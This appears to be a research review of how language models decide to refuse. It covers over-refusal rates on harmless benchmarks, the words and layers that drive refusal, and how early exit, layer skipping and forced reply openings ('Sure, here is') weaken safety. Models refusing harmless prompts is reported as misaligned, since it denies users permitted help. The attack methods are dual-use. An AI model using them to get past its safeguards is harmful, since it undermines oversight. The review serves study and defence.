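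Small models can still refuse many harmless prompts after safety training. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered only 66% to 79% of the harmless XSTest prompts after a standard form of safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), training on a fixed refusal message led to refusals of 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. Both figures matter because a model can avoid unnecessary refusals by rarely refusing anything. The model in *IndicGuard* refused none of the harmless prompts but handled only 59% of the unsafe ones correctly.

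A model with a high XSTest score can still refuse harmless questions elsewhere. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark. The three other models in the comparison refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks.

XSTest's main limitation for studying late reversals is that it scores only the reply. A model that answers the Python question may have represented it as harmful at first and then corrected itself, or it may never have been misled. A refusal is equally hard to interpret, since the model may have failed to take "process" into account or may refuse most requests containing "kill".

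### Which tokens trigger refusal?

Alarming words and actual harm both make refusal more likely. Kwon separated their effects using four groups of 120 prompts, one for each combination of harmful or harmless content and alarming or ordinary wording. In a logistic regression, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12), and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). The prompts came from different public collections, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

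*Which Words a Model Fears* measured the effect of single words in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that most of the models refused, replacing the most alarming word with a milder synonym lowered refusals by 5 to 29 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for replacing a neutral word. A model's reply can therefore depend on wording even when the request stays the same.

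In Qwen3.5-4B, a harmful word's effect on refusal was easier to predict from the hidden states at the last two template tokens than from those at the word itself. The experiment compared hidden states after either a harmful word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", was added to the end of a prompt. At the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted any change in refusal. At the last two template tokens, different harmful words shifted the states in a similar direction. The size of this shift correlated at 0.65 with the change in refusal, even for prompts and words not used to find that direction.

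A late correction may still be possible, because much of the link to refusal seems to form after the alarming word. But the added word came at the end of the user's text, so there were no later words to make it harmless.

To examine whether models make enough use of the harmless noun, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the final input token. In most layers, nouns in harmless prompts that sound alarming received less attention than nouns in ordinary harmless prompts or in harmful ones. When Llama-3-8B refused the Python request, it gave little attention to "kill" and "process".

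Simply increasing attention to the noun didn't solve the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead weakened certain attention heads, chosen because they attended more to harmless nouns than to harmful ones in otherwise identical requests. This raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3-8B answered from 79% to 93%, and a second adjustment, to the output probabilities, raised it to 99%. When they kept the second adjustment but weakened the heads that scored lowest on this measure, the model still answered 95% of harmless prompts, but its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 49%, compared with 84% for the chosen heads. The chosen heads therefore matter for distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, but too little attention to the noun may not be what causes the refusals.

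Phrasing can trigger a refusal even without an alarming word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and kept the remaining phrasing. The hidden states of this phrasing were closer to those of harmless requests that models refused than to those of harmless requests they answered. In *Mood Matters* (2026), a model refused 25% of harmless requests phrased as commands and 30% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmful requests most often in these two forms. Grammatical form is often clear from the first few words, so it can affect the model long before a reversal.

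### Does it matter where the harmful words are?

Researchers have moved harmful text around within prompts, with mixed results:

- *Which Words a Model Fears* inserted an unrelated harmful word into 321 prompts. Refusals by Qwen3.5-4B rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end.
- *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) placed harmful sentences in inputs of 1,500 tokens. Llama 3 identified them best at the beginning and worst at the end.
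- *LongGuard* (2026) tested separate safety models that check prompts for harm. They detected it better at either end than in the middle, by a margin that grew from 7 to 31 points as prompts became longer, before narrowing at the greatest length.
- *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that most models were more likely to produce harmful output when the harmful text was in the middle.
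- *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread pieces of a harmful goal through long prompts. Their position made little difference to GPT-oss-120b.

Harmful text at the end of a prompt can affect refusal, but it doesn't consistently have a larger effect there than at the beginning. These experiments moved harmful text without using later words to change its meaning, so they test whether models detect harm, not whether they revise an earlier judgment.

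The order of harmless content can also affect refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a task about the model's own autonomy. The refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no explanation, so they may not reflect how the model itself processed the prompt.

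Whether an excuse comes before or after the request should matter, because only an earlier excuse can change how the model represents the request's words. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that an excuse after the request can still affect the model's states where the assistant's turn begins.

Justifying a request at the start of a prompt doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to refuse it. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt began with a claim of legal authority. In the category most prone to refusal, Apertus refused 34 of 200 requests when the prompt included a statement that the request came from a lawyer, and 57 when that statement was reworded. Both counts were well above the count without any statement.

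*Which Words a Model Fears* provides some evidence on late additions. It tested single words that suggested a legitimate setting, such as an educational, professional or fictional one. None of the six kinds of word clearly reduced refusals, and words suggesting containment increased them by 7.5 points. Words for a style of writing, such as "whimsical", reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 30 points compared with neutral words. However, a single word is a poor substitute for a full explanation, and no experiment appears to compare placing the same excuse before a request with placing it after.

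Phrases that suggest a bad purpose can have a large effect on refusals. In the same paper, deleting phrases such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" from 57 harmless prompts that models had refused reduced refusals by between 4 and 50 points, depending on the model. The phrases were not always at the end of the prompt, so the result supports the idea that a stated purpose matters but doesn't isolate the effect of a late reversal.

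### How to test a late reversal

The closest existing measurements don't follow the harm score across the word that reverses a request. Doda's scores drop sharply by the end of harmless XSTest prompts, which could mean that Llama first treated the prompts as harmful and then corrected this, but Doda didn't line up the scores with the reversing words. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks harm across layers at the last token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) plots scores token by token, but for models' reasoning.

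A direct test could use pairs of requests that are identical until the reversing word. A model's states are the same for "How do I break into acting?" and "How do I break into garages?" until the last word. For the opposite reversal, the parcel request could end with "comes to me" or "comes to her". Researchers would need many such pairs, balanced so that particular words didn't predict the label. They would also need to keep grammatical form and final punctuation the same.

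Each late reversal would need a version that reveals the meaning early, such as "In acting, how do I break in?" This keeps the alarming word but gives the model the harmless topic first. Both versions could then continue with the same neutral text, such as a question about how long it usually takes. At the $k$-th token of this shared ending, the residue would be

$$R_k = s_k(\text{late}) - s_k(\text{early}),$$

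where $s_k$ is the harm score from a probe trained on tokens throughout requests. If the late version scored 0.35 and the early one 0.15, the residue would be 0.20.

The shared ending could be 0, 5, 20 or 80 tokens long, always followed by the template. With no shared ending, the comparison would begin at the template tokens. If the model needs more positions to correct its first reading, the residue should shrink as the ending grows. A separate set of requests should vary the distance between the alarming word and the reversal, since a long misleading opening may strengthen the first reading.

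Researchers should also sample replies and compare refusal rates, because a falling harm score wouldn't prove that the model had corrected its decision. They could then patch the states at "break" from the early version into the late one. If this reduced refusals, the model would still have been using the first reading. If it changed nothing, even when researchers patched the states at every word before the reversal, that would be evidence for reanalysis.

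## At which layer does the judgement form, and what if computation stops early?

At the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of a request can be read from a model's early or middle layers, but refusal also depends on later layers. A system that skips later layers to save time can therefore fail to refuse a request even when its earlier layers contain evidence that the request is harmful. Most of the models behind these findings have between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

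The point at which a model commits to treating a request as harmful can be located by layer as well as by token. When reading a prompt, a model typically runs each layer over all the tokens before it starts the next, so the last template token goes through layer 1 at the same time as the first word of the request. Attention in a given layer can use only the states that earlier tokens had when they entered that layer. So if the state at "bomb" first becomes a clear sign of harm in layer 15, no later token can use that information before layer 16.

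### From a reading of harm to words of refusal

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They took harmful requests from three public collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless ones. They then trained two weak classifiers for every layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. One classifier was linear, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons.

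Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing, because the state there encodes only the last token. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. Base models gave about the same results, so the distinction doesn't come from safety training. Some of this early accuracy may come from vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words can also separate such collections of harmful and harmless requests.

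Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the same position. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the early layers decoded to meaningless tokens. At around layers 16 to 24, harmful requests decoded to words with a negative tone and harmless ones to positive words. The last layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. In the matching base model, both kinds of request decoded to neutral format words such as "answer". Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to distinguish harmful requests during pretraining, and that safety training links this distinction to refusal.

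An experiment tested this link by replacing the layer-23 state at the last position of harmful requests with one from a harmless request, only while the model computed its first reply token. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7b-chat. At this late layer, the state already carries much of the choice of the first word, so the result shows that refusal depends on the state at layer 23, but not that the refusal arose in the middle layers.

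### What later work changed

Later studies mostly support the order of events, with harm readable before refusal, but they disagree about the layers because they measure different things.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the logit lens and found that "sorry" first became the top-ranked token at layer 22 or 23 in all 17 refusals examined, but the paper warns that this doesn't identify a causal decision point. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the last layers of a reasoning model suppress refusal words at the first output token, even when the model later refuses.

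Measurements based on directions suggest a more gradual change. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that in Gemma and Llama models, the states of harmful prompts become steadily more similar to the refusal direction up to the layer where that direction was measured. Some of this increase is expected, because each layer adds to the state it receives, so the states at neighbouring layers are similar. *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers.

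Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied weights instead of hidden states. In each of two model pairs, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training. They tested the hybrids on sets of 30 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. Copying all the MLP weights restored 17 to 27 refusals per set in the Qwen-based pair and 4 to 21 in the Llama pair. Copying the attention weights restored 2 to 10 in the Qwen-based pair and 0 to 5 in the Llama pair.

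Zong and colleagues added MLP weights four layers at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. These layers come well before those where the logit lens finds refusal words, so safety training may make an important change in the early layers that becomes visible as words only later. Adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, though, so the blocks don't act independently.

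### How a harm score grows with depth

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* follows harm through all the layers at the prompt's last token. It computes a separate harm direction $v_l$ for each layer and measures how closely the hidden state $h_l$ points along it:

$$p_l(x) = \left\langle \frac{h_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert},\ \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert} \right\rangle.$$

The score is a cosine similarity. The directions come from linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference of means but gives less weight to features that vary a lot among prompts of the same kind.

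In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and ended at about 0.4 or higher. The scores for harmless prompts stayed flat or wavered around zero.

A small difference can separate two groups if it is consistent, so a score near zero can be compatible with the accurate early classifiers of Zhou and colleagues. Suppose that at one layer all the harmful prompts score between 0.02 and 0.03 and all the harmless ones between 0 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.015 would separate them perfectly. Each layer has its own direction, so a rising score across layers doesn't prove that a single signal is growing.

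The layer where the score first crosses a set threshold varies with the type of harm. In Llama it averaged 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. The paper attributes the steady rise in score across layers for jailbreaks to the way they reveal their intent gradually. But a jailbreak reveals its intent over successive tokens, whereas these scores all come from the last token, after the model has read the whole text. An early crossing could mean that the model detects the style of a jailbreak in earlier layers than it detects the meaning of a direct request.

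The harm direction affects behaviour, and the size of the effect depends on the layer. The experiment used 200 jailbreaks that the models would normally refuse and removed the direction at one layer at a time. Removing it where the score rose most steeply, typically at layers 14 to 18, cut Llama's refusal rate from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at layer 4 cut the rate only to 89%, and at layer 30 to 88%. Similarly, in Foo and Lee's audio models, harm was readable at an earlier layer than the one where removing it mattered.

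The signal also persists when a prompt ends with some harmless text. The paper's detector, HERALD, summarises each prompt's scores in seven numbers, such as the final value and the first layer above the threshold. Its F1 score on Llama was 86.3 without padding, 85.0 with 50 harmless tokens after the jailbreak and 81.5 with 200. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Here it is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

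### Why does the first token score so well?

The next table gives HERALD's F1 when it reads different layers or tokens.

| What the detector reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, all layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Last token, early third of layers | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Last token, middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Last token, late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
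| Average over all tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Random directions instead of harm directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The last token does best, as expected. The first token's result is strange, because that token has no earlier tokens to attend to. If it is the template's opening marker, its state is identical for every prompt, so a detector reading it must give every prompt the same label. One of the two classes then has an F1 of zero, and the average F1 can't exceed 50.

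If the first token is instead the user's first word, that word alone would have to be enough to label about four in five prompts correctly to reach 80 on a balanced test. Words such as "How" and "Write" open both harmful and harmless requests, so this would require test sets in which the two kinds of prompt begin very differently. Alternatively, the experiment may have read a different position from the one named. Training a classifier on only the first word of each prompt would help to determine which explanation is right.

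The random directions have no connection to harm, yet they reach about 77 to 80, so much of the detector's performance comes from general differences between the two sets of prompts. The harm directions add about nine points. These results are reasonable evidence that harm is easier to read in later layers, but the first token's score of 80 isn't evidence that a model recognises harm before reading the request.

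### How the answer format changes the build-up of refusal

The depth at which refusal builds up also depends on how the user asks for the answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, showed this with a tuned lens. A tuned lens is a logit lens with a learned translation for each layer, which makes the middle layers easier to decode:

$$p^{(l)}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}_f\big(A_l h^{(l)}(x) + b_l\big)\Big)_y.$$

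Here $A_l$ is a matrix, $b_l$ is an offset and $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the model's final normalisation step. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the predictions from layer $l$ match the model's actual output as closely as possible.

The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Epifantsev and colleagues asked each question in its original form, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and again without the answer options. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used the probability of "I" as a sign of refusal, because 99.5% of the model's refusals began with that word, compared with 1.7% of its other replies.

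For open questions that Llama often refused, the probability of "I" rose gradually between layers 11 and 25. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the refusal words rose between layers 16 and 35. In the multiple-choice version, the probability of the correct letter jumped at layers 15 to 18 in Llama and 22 to 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal words stayed near zero in every layer. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, even those they usually refused in open form.

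The instruction to give only a letter lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05 in multiple-choice versions of questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

This doesn't prove that choosing a letter blocks the refusal computation. A letter and "I" are alternatives for the same position in the reply, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. Epifantsev and colleagues also trained a separate lens for each format. The outputs used to train the multiple-choice lens were nearly all letters, so it had little chance to learn what a developing refusal looks like.

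The refusal direction is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the next word. At layer 11 in Llama, the states for usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with this direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form, but only about 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters restored a little refusal, raising the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. In Qwen, the difference in similarity was weak, and switching off heads did not restore refusal.

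### Stopping when the next word seems certain

A model normally runs every layer for every token, even when the next word is obvious. Early exit saves this work by producing a token from a middle layer. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, gave an influential version of the rule. After each layer $l$, the system computes a confidence $c_t^{(l)}$ for reply token $t$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda_t$. It stops at

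$$l^{*} = \min\{\, l : c_t^{(l)} \ge \lambda_t \,\}$$

and writes the word that layer $l^{*}$ predicts. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system uses the last one.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" tested three measures of confidence: the gap between the two highest word probabilities, the similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers, and a small classifier trained to predict whether the word chosen early would match the final layer's choice. When a token stops early, the skipped layers have no states for later tokens to attend to, so the system copies the last computed state into those layers. In tests on summarising, translating and answering questions, the method made models up to three times as fast.

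Stopping early is risky for refusal because a middle layer may strongly favour the wrong opening. Suppose layer 16 gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55 and "I" a probability of 0.25 (invented values). The gap is 0.30, so a system that stops when the gap exceeds 0.25 writes "Sure", even if later layers would have made "I" the most likely word. Schuster and colleagues found that mistakes near the start of a text damage it more than later ones, and they made the threshold slightly stricter at the start. With a base setting of 0.8, the threshold begins at 0.82 and falls towards 0.72.

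Their models had an encoder that always processed the prompt through all its layers, so early exit affected only how they generated the output. Chat models today usually have no separate encoder, and a system that skips layers may also skip them while processing the request.

A model that stops computing early can agree with the full model on most tokens and still make serious errors. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested early exit at half depth and set the threshold so that 90% of early tokens were among the full model's likely choices. On arithmetic problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could then produce 96% of its tokens early, compared with 8% on explanations in Chinese. But three models that each answered 60 arithmetic questions correctly at full depth got only 10 to 28 of them right with early exit. Early exit may also turn a refusal into an answer by changing the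 opening word, just as one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

### Skipping layers in a safety-trained model

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) measured how layer skipping affects refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies to 8% of the prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The rate rose to 42% for FlexiDepth, a version that can skip whole layers, and 31% for DiffSkip, which skips only MLP steps. DiffSkip's replies fell into repetition 92% of the time, so the FlexiDepth result is clearer evidence.

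They then made FlexiDepth run all its layers during the reading phase, the writing phase or both.

| Layers run in full during | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| Reading only | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| Writing only | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 7.2% |

The 41.7% may come from a different set of prompts, since it equals 40 out of 96 and the other WildJailbreak figures don't match any whole number out of 96. The other three rows still show that reading the prompt at full depth matters much more for refusing jailbreaks than writing at full depth. This fits the evidence that models largely settle on refusal by the end of the template. But the model also predicts the first token of its reply in the reading phase, so the effect could come from a better judgement of the request or from a better choice of first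 token.

More computation doesn't always reduce harmful replies. When Li and Harris restored a single layer while the model read the prompt, the share of harmful replies fell from 50% to 21.9% for layer 18 or 20, but only to 46.9% for layer 23, and didn't change for layer 32. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its reply also had no effect.

### Readable at layer 16, reversible afterwards

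FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 of the model's 32 layers and can skip only later ones. Li and Harris trained a probe at every layer on the final input token to test whether the skipped layers were needed to recognise harm. The layer 16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946, so skipping leaves this information intact. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

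The next experiment varied whether the model ran a single later layer while reading the prompt. The model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. It complied with a request to write an exposé from unverified online claims when it skipped layer 20, and refused when it ran that layer. The layer-16 probe had marked both requests as clearly harmful.

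Such reversals were rare. Counting only cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one layer changed refusal to compliance in 6 combinations of prompt and layer and left the refusal in place in 170. Running a missing layer produced a refusal in one case. The outcome can therefore still change after harm is readable, but for most refusals no single later layer was decisive.

In another test, Li and Harris copied the layer-16 state at the final input token from a request about exploiting security flaws into one about repairing them. The model began by saying it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined the repairs. In this single example, the copied state changed the opening of the response but not the task.

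### A router that chooses which layers to run

Li and Harris's SafeDepth adds a small network called a router to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each token and layer, the router uses the hidden state, the layer's number and the phase to select whether the layer is run or skipped. A skipped layer still stores the keys and values that later tokens need for attention, and a small adapter estimates the state the full layer would have produced.

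Training has two stages. In the first, the router and adapters learn to save computation while keeping the output close to that of the full model. The second stage adds safety, using whole replies:

1. Find a harmful request that the current choice of layers answers unsafely.
2. Change the decision at one layer for all the prompt's tokens, and generate a new reply.
3. If the new reply is safe, go back to the original choices and change that layer for one token at a time, to find which tokens matter.
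4. If no single change is enough, try small combinations.
5. Train the router to prefer the changes that worked, and use harmless requests to check that it doesn't start refusing them.

A helpful change can be to skip a layer or to run one. After training, the router selects without an outside judge.

| | Full Llama-3-8B | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
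| Harmful replies, human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT (plain requests) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 67.0% | 65.5% | 58.8% |

SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth on every set of harmful requests, but it is still much less safe than the full model on jailbreaks. Skipping layers reduced refusals of plain harmful requests only slightly, so a safety test without jailbreaks would have missed most of the problem.

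The savings also depend on the request. SafeDepth needed 30% less computation than the full model on maths problems, but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its replies averaged 252 tokens against the full model's 123. A short refusal takes little computation even at full depth.

### Running the same layers fewer times

Some newer models are designed with adjustable depth. A recurrent-depth model passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times, and whoever runs it chooses the number of passes, or loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro family of such models, reported that with more loops, harmful prompts became easier to separate from harmless ones and replies became safer.

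*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) found that running fewer loops changed refusal behaviour much more than recognition of harm. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after all four. The refusal gap in the next table is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

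| Model | Loops | Harmful requests helped with | Refusal gap | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 3.8% | 0.83 | 77.5% |
| | 2 | 20.5% | 0.64 | 69.2% |
| | 1 | 62.2% | 0.13 | 30.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 3.5% | 0.83 | 80.0% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 0.80 | 78.3% |
| | 1 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 51.7% |

Azizi and colleagues excluded replies that were too repetitive to be useful, so the rise in harmful help doesn't come from counting broken text. The larger model lost little at half depth. With one loop, all three models in this comparison lost a larger share of their refusal gap than of their maths ability. The difference was clearly more than chance only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

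The effect also depends on whether a model can still produce sensible text when computation stops early. When Azizi and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model without loops, to half its layers, it solved almost no maths problems, and its replies to nearly all prompts, harmful or not, counted as refusals. It had lost its ability to answer questions in general, whereas the looped models could still answer and no longer refused.

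### Saving computation without losing refusals

A developer who reduces a model's depth needs to repeat the safety tests at the new depth, including tests with jailbreaks. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute, since Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its maths accuracy at two loops but helped with five times as many harmful requests.

Letting the model decide when to stop doesn't restore the safety lost by stopping early. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's early-exit rules used almost the same number of loops on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Such rules predict whether more computation would help, and they aren't designed to give extra depth to requests the model should refuse. Choosing a depth for each request didn't recover the lost safety either.

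Changing the training worked better. Ordinary safety training made the shallow model safer mainly by making it refuse 86.5% of harmless requests. When Azizi and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during safety training, the refusal gap at one loop was 0.40, versus 0.12 with ordinary training. On Huginn, a looped model with a different design, training with random depths kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4% at every setting from 1 to 32 loops, without reducing accuracy at full depth.

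A system could also use the harm signal that remains when computation stops early. A probe at layer 16 or after the first loop could send suspicious requests through the full model and let the rest use less computation. Neither paper tested this, and the probe would have the weaknesses described earlier.

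## Can the decision still change once the reply has begun?

The decision can change in either direction. A model that was about to refuse will often comply if someone else writes the first few words of its reply. It can also start a harmful answer, then stop and refuse. Researchers can detect a planned refusal at the end of the template, but that plan is firm only while the model generates its own opening words.

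### Safety training that covers only the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models with their base versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. They then ran both versions of each model over these answers and measured how far their predictions differed at each token. For token $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

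$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then about 1.15. If the chat model gives 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.02.

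For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, each chat model predicted the next words much as its base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. Two models may also agree more later in a text because the earlier words narrow down what can follow. That can't fully explain the drop, because the divergence over later tokens stayed much higher when Qi and colleagues trained Llama further, in a way described below.

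Shallow alignment can make a model look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by making the first token, $h_1$, very unlikely. If that token appears anyway, the rest of the answer may be as likely as it was before safety training.

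The first words of a reply also affect how base models continue it. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can't explain the drop, because the base model had none. A model can learn from ordinary writing that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

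Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training has little effect past the opening of a reply. People who write example replies would not naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it wrote itself, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

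### Training a model to recover

The remedy was to supply the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. Half the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise Qi and colleagues drew it at random from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

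The first term makes a refusal more likely even after part of a harmful answer. The second preserves the model's original answers $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$. The experiment used 256 harmful examples, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful reply.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
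| Forced opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG text after the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Without an attack, the original model almost never gave a harmful reply. Forcing the first five tokens of its reply caused most of the increase in harmful replies, and forcing another 35 added only 15 percentage points. Recovery training barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

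The last row of the table involves no forced text. Over enough random draws, the model sometimes samples a first word that doesn't belong to a refusal and continues from there. Recovery training helped here too, which suggests that such an opening has much the same effect whether the model samples it or an attacker supplies it.

Fine-tuning provides further evidence that the first tokens matter. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the start of the reply. In a longer run, the rate was 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on such examples, but 4.6% when Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the predictions close to the original model's, mainly over the first five tokens.

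### What a forced opening leaves intact

When a model complies after a forced opening, evidence of harm is still available in its states over the prompt, because nothing in the reply can alter them. Kwon studied why this evidence doesn't lead to refusal, using the forced opening "Sure, here is". The main experiments used four chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, usually with 100 harmful requests, and two larger models served as checks.

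| Model | Refusals without forced opening | Refusals with forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so an evasive reply could be counted as compliance. Of 50 replies checked from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 had no refusal phrase, and 45 of those contained harmful content.

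In the same model, a harm probe at the last prompt token gave an average score of 0.975 to harmful requests that the model answered after the forced opening, 0.966 to refused ones and 0.055 to harmless ones. The similarity of the first two scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The model still refused so few requests after the forced opening that Kwon took the refused group from the same kind of requests without it. The two groups therefore contain largely the same prompts, and an opening that comes after a prompt can't change the state at the prompt's last token.

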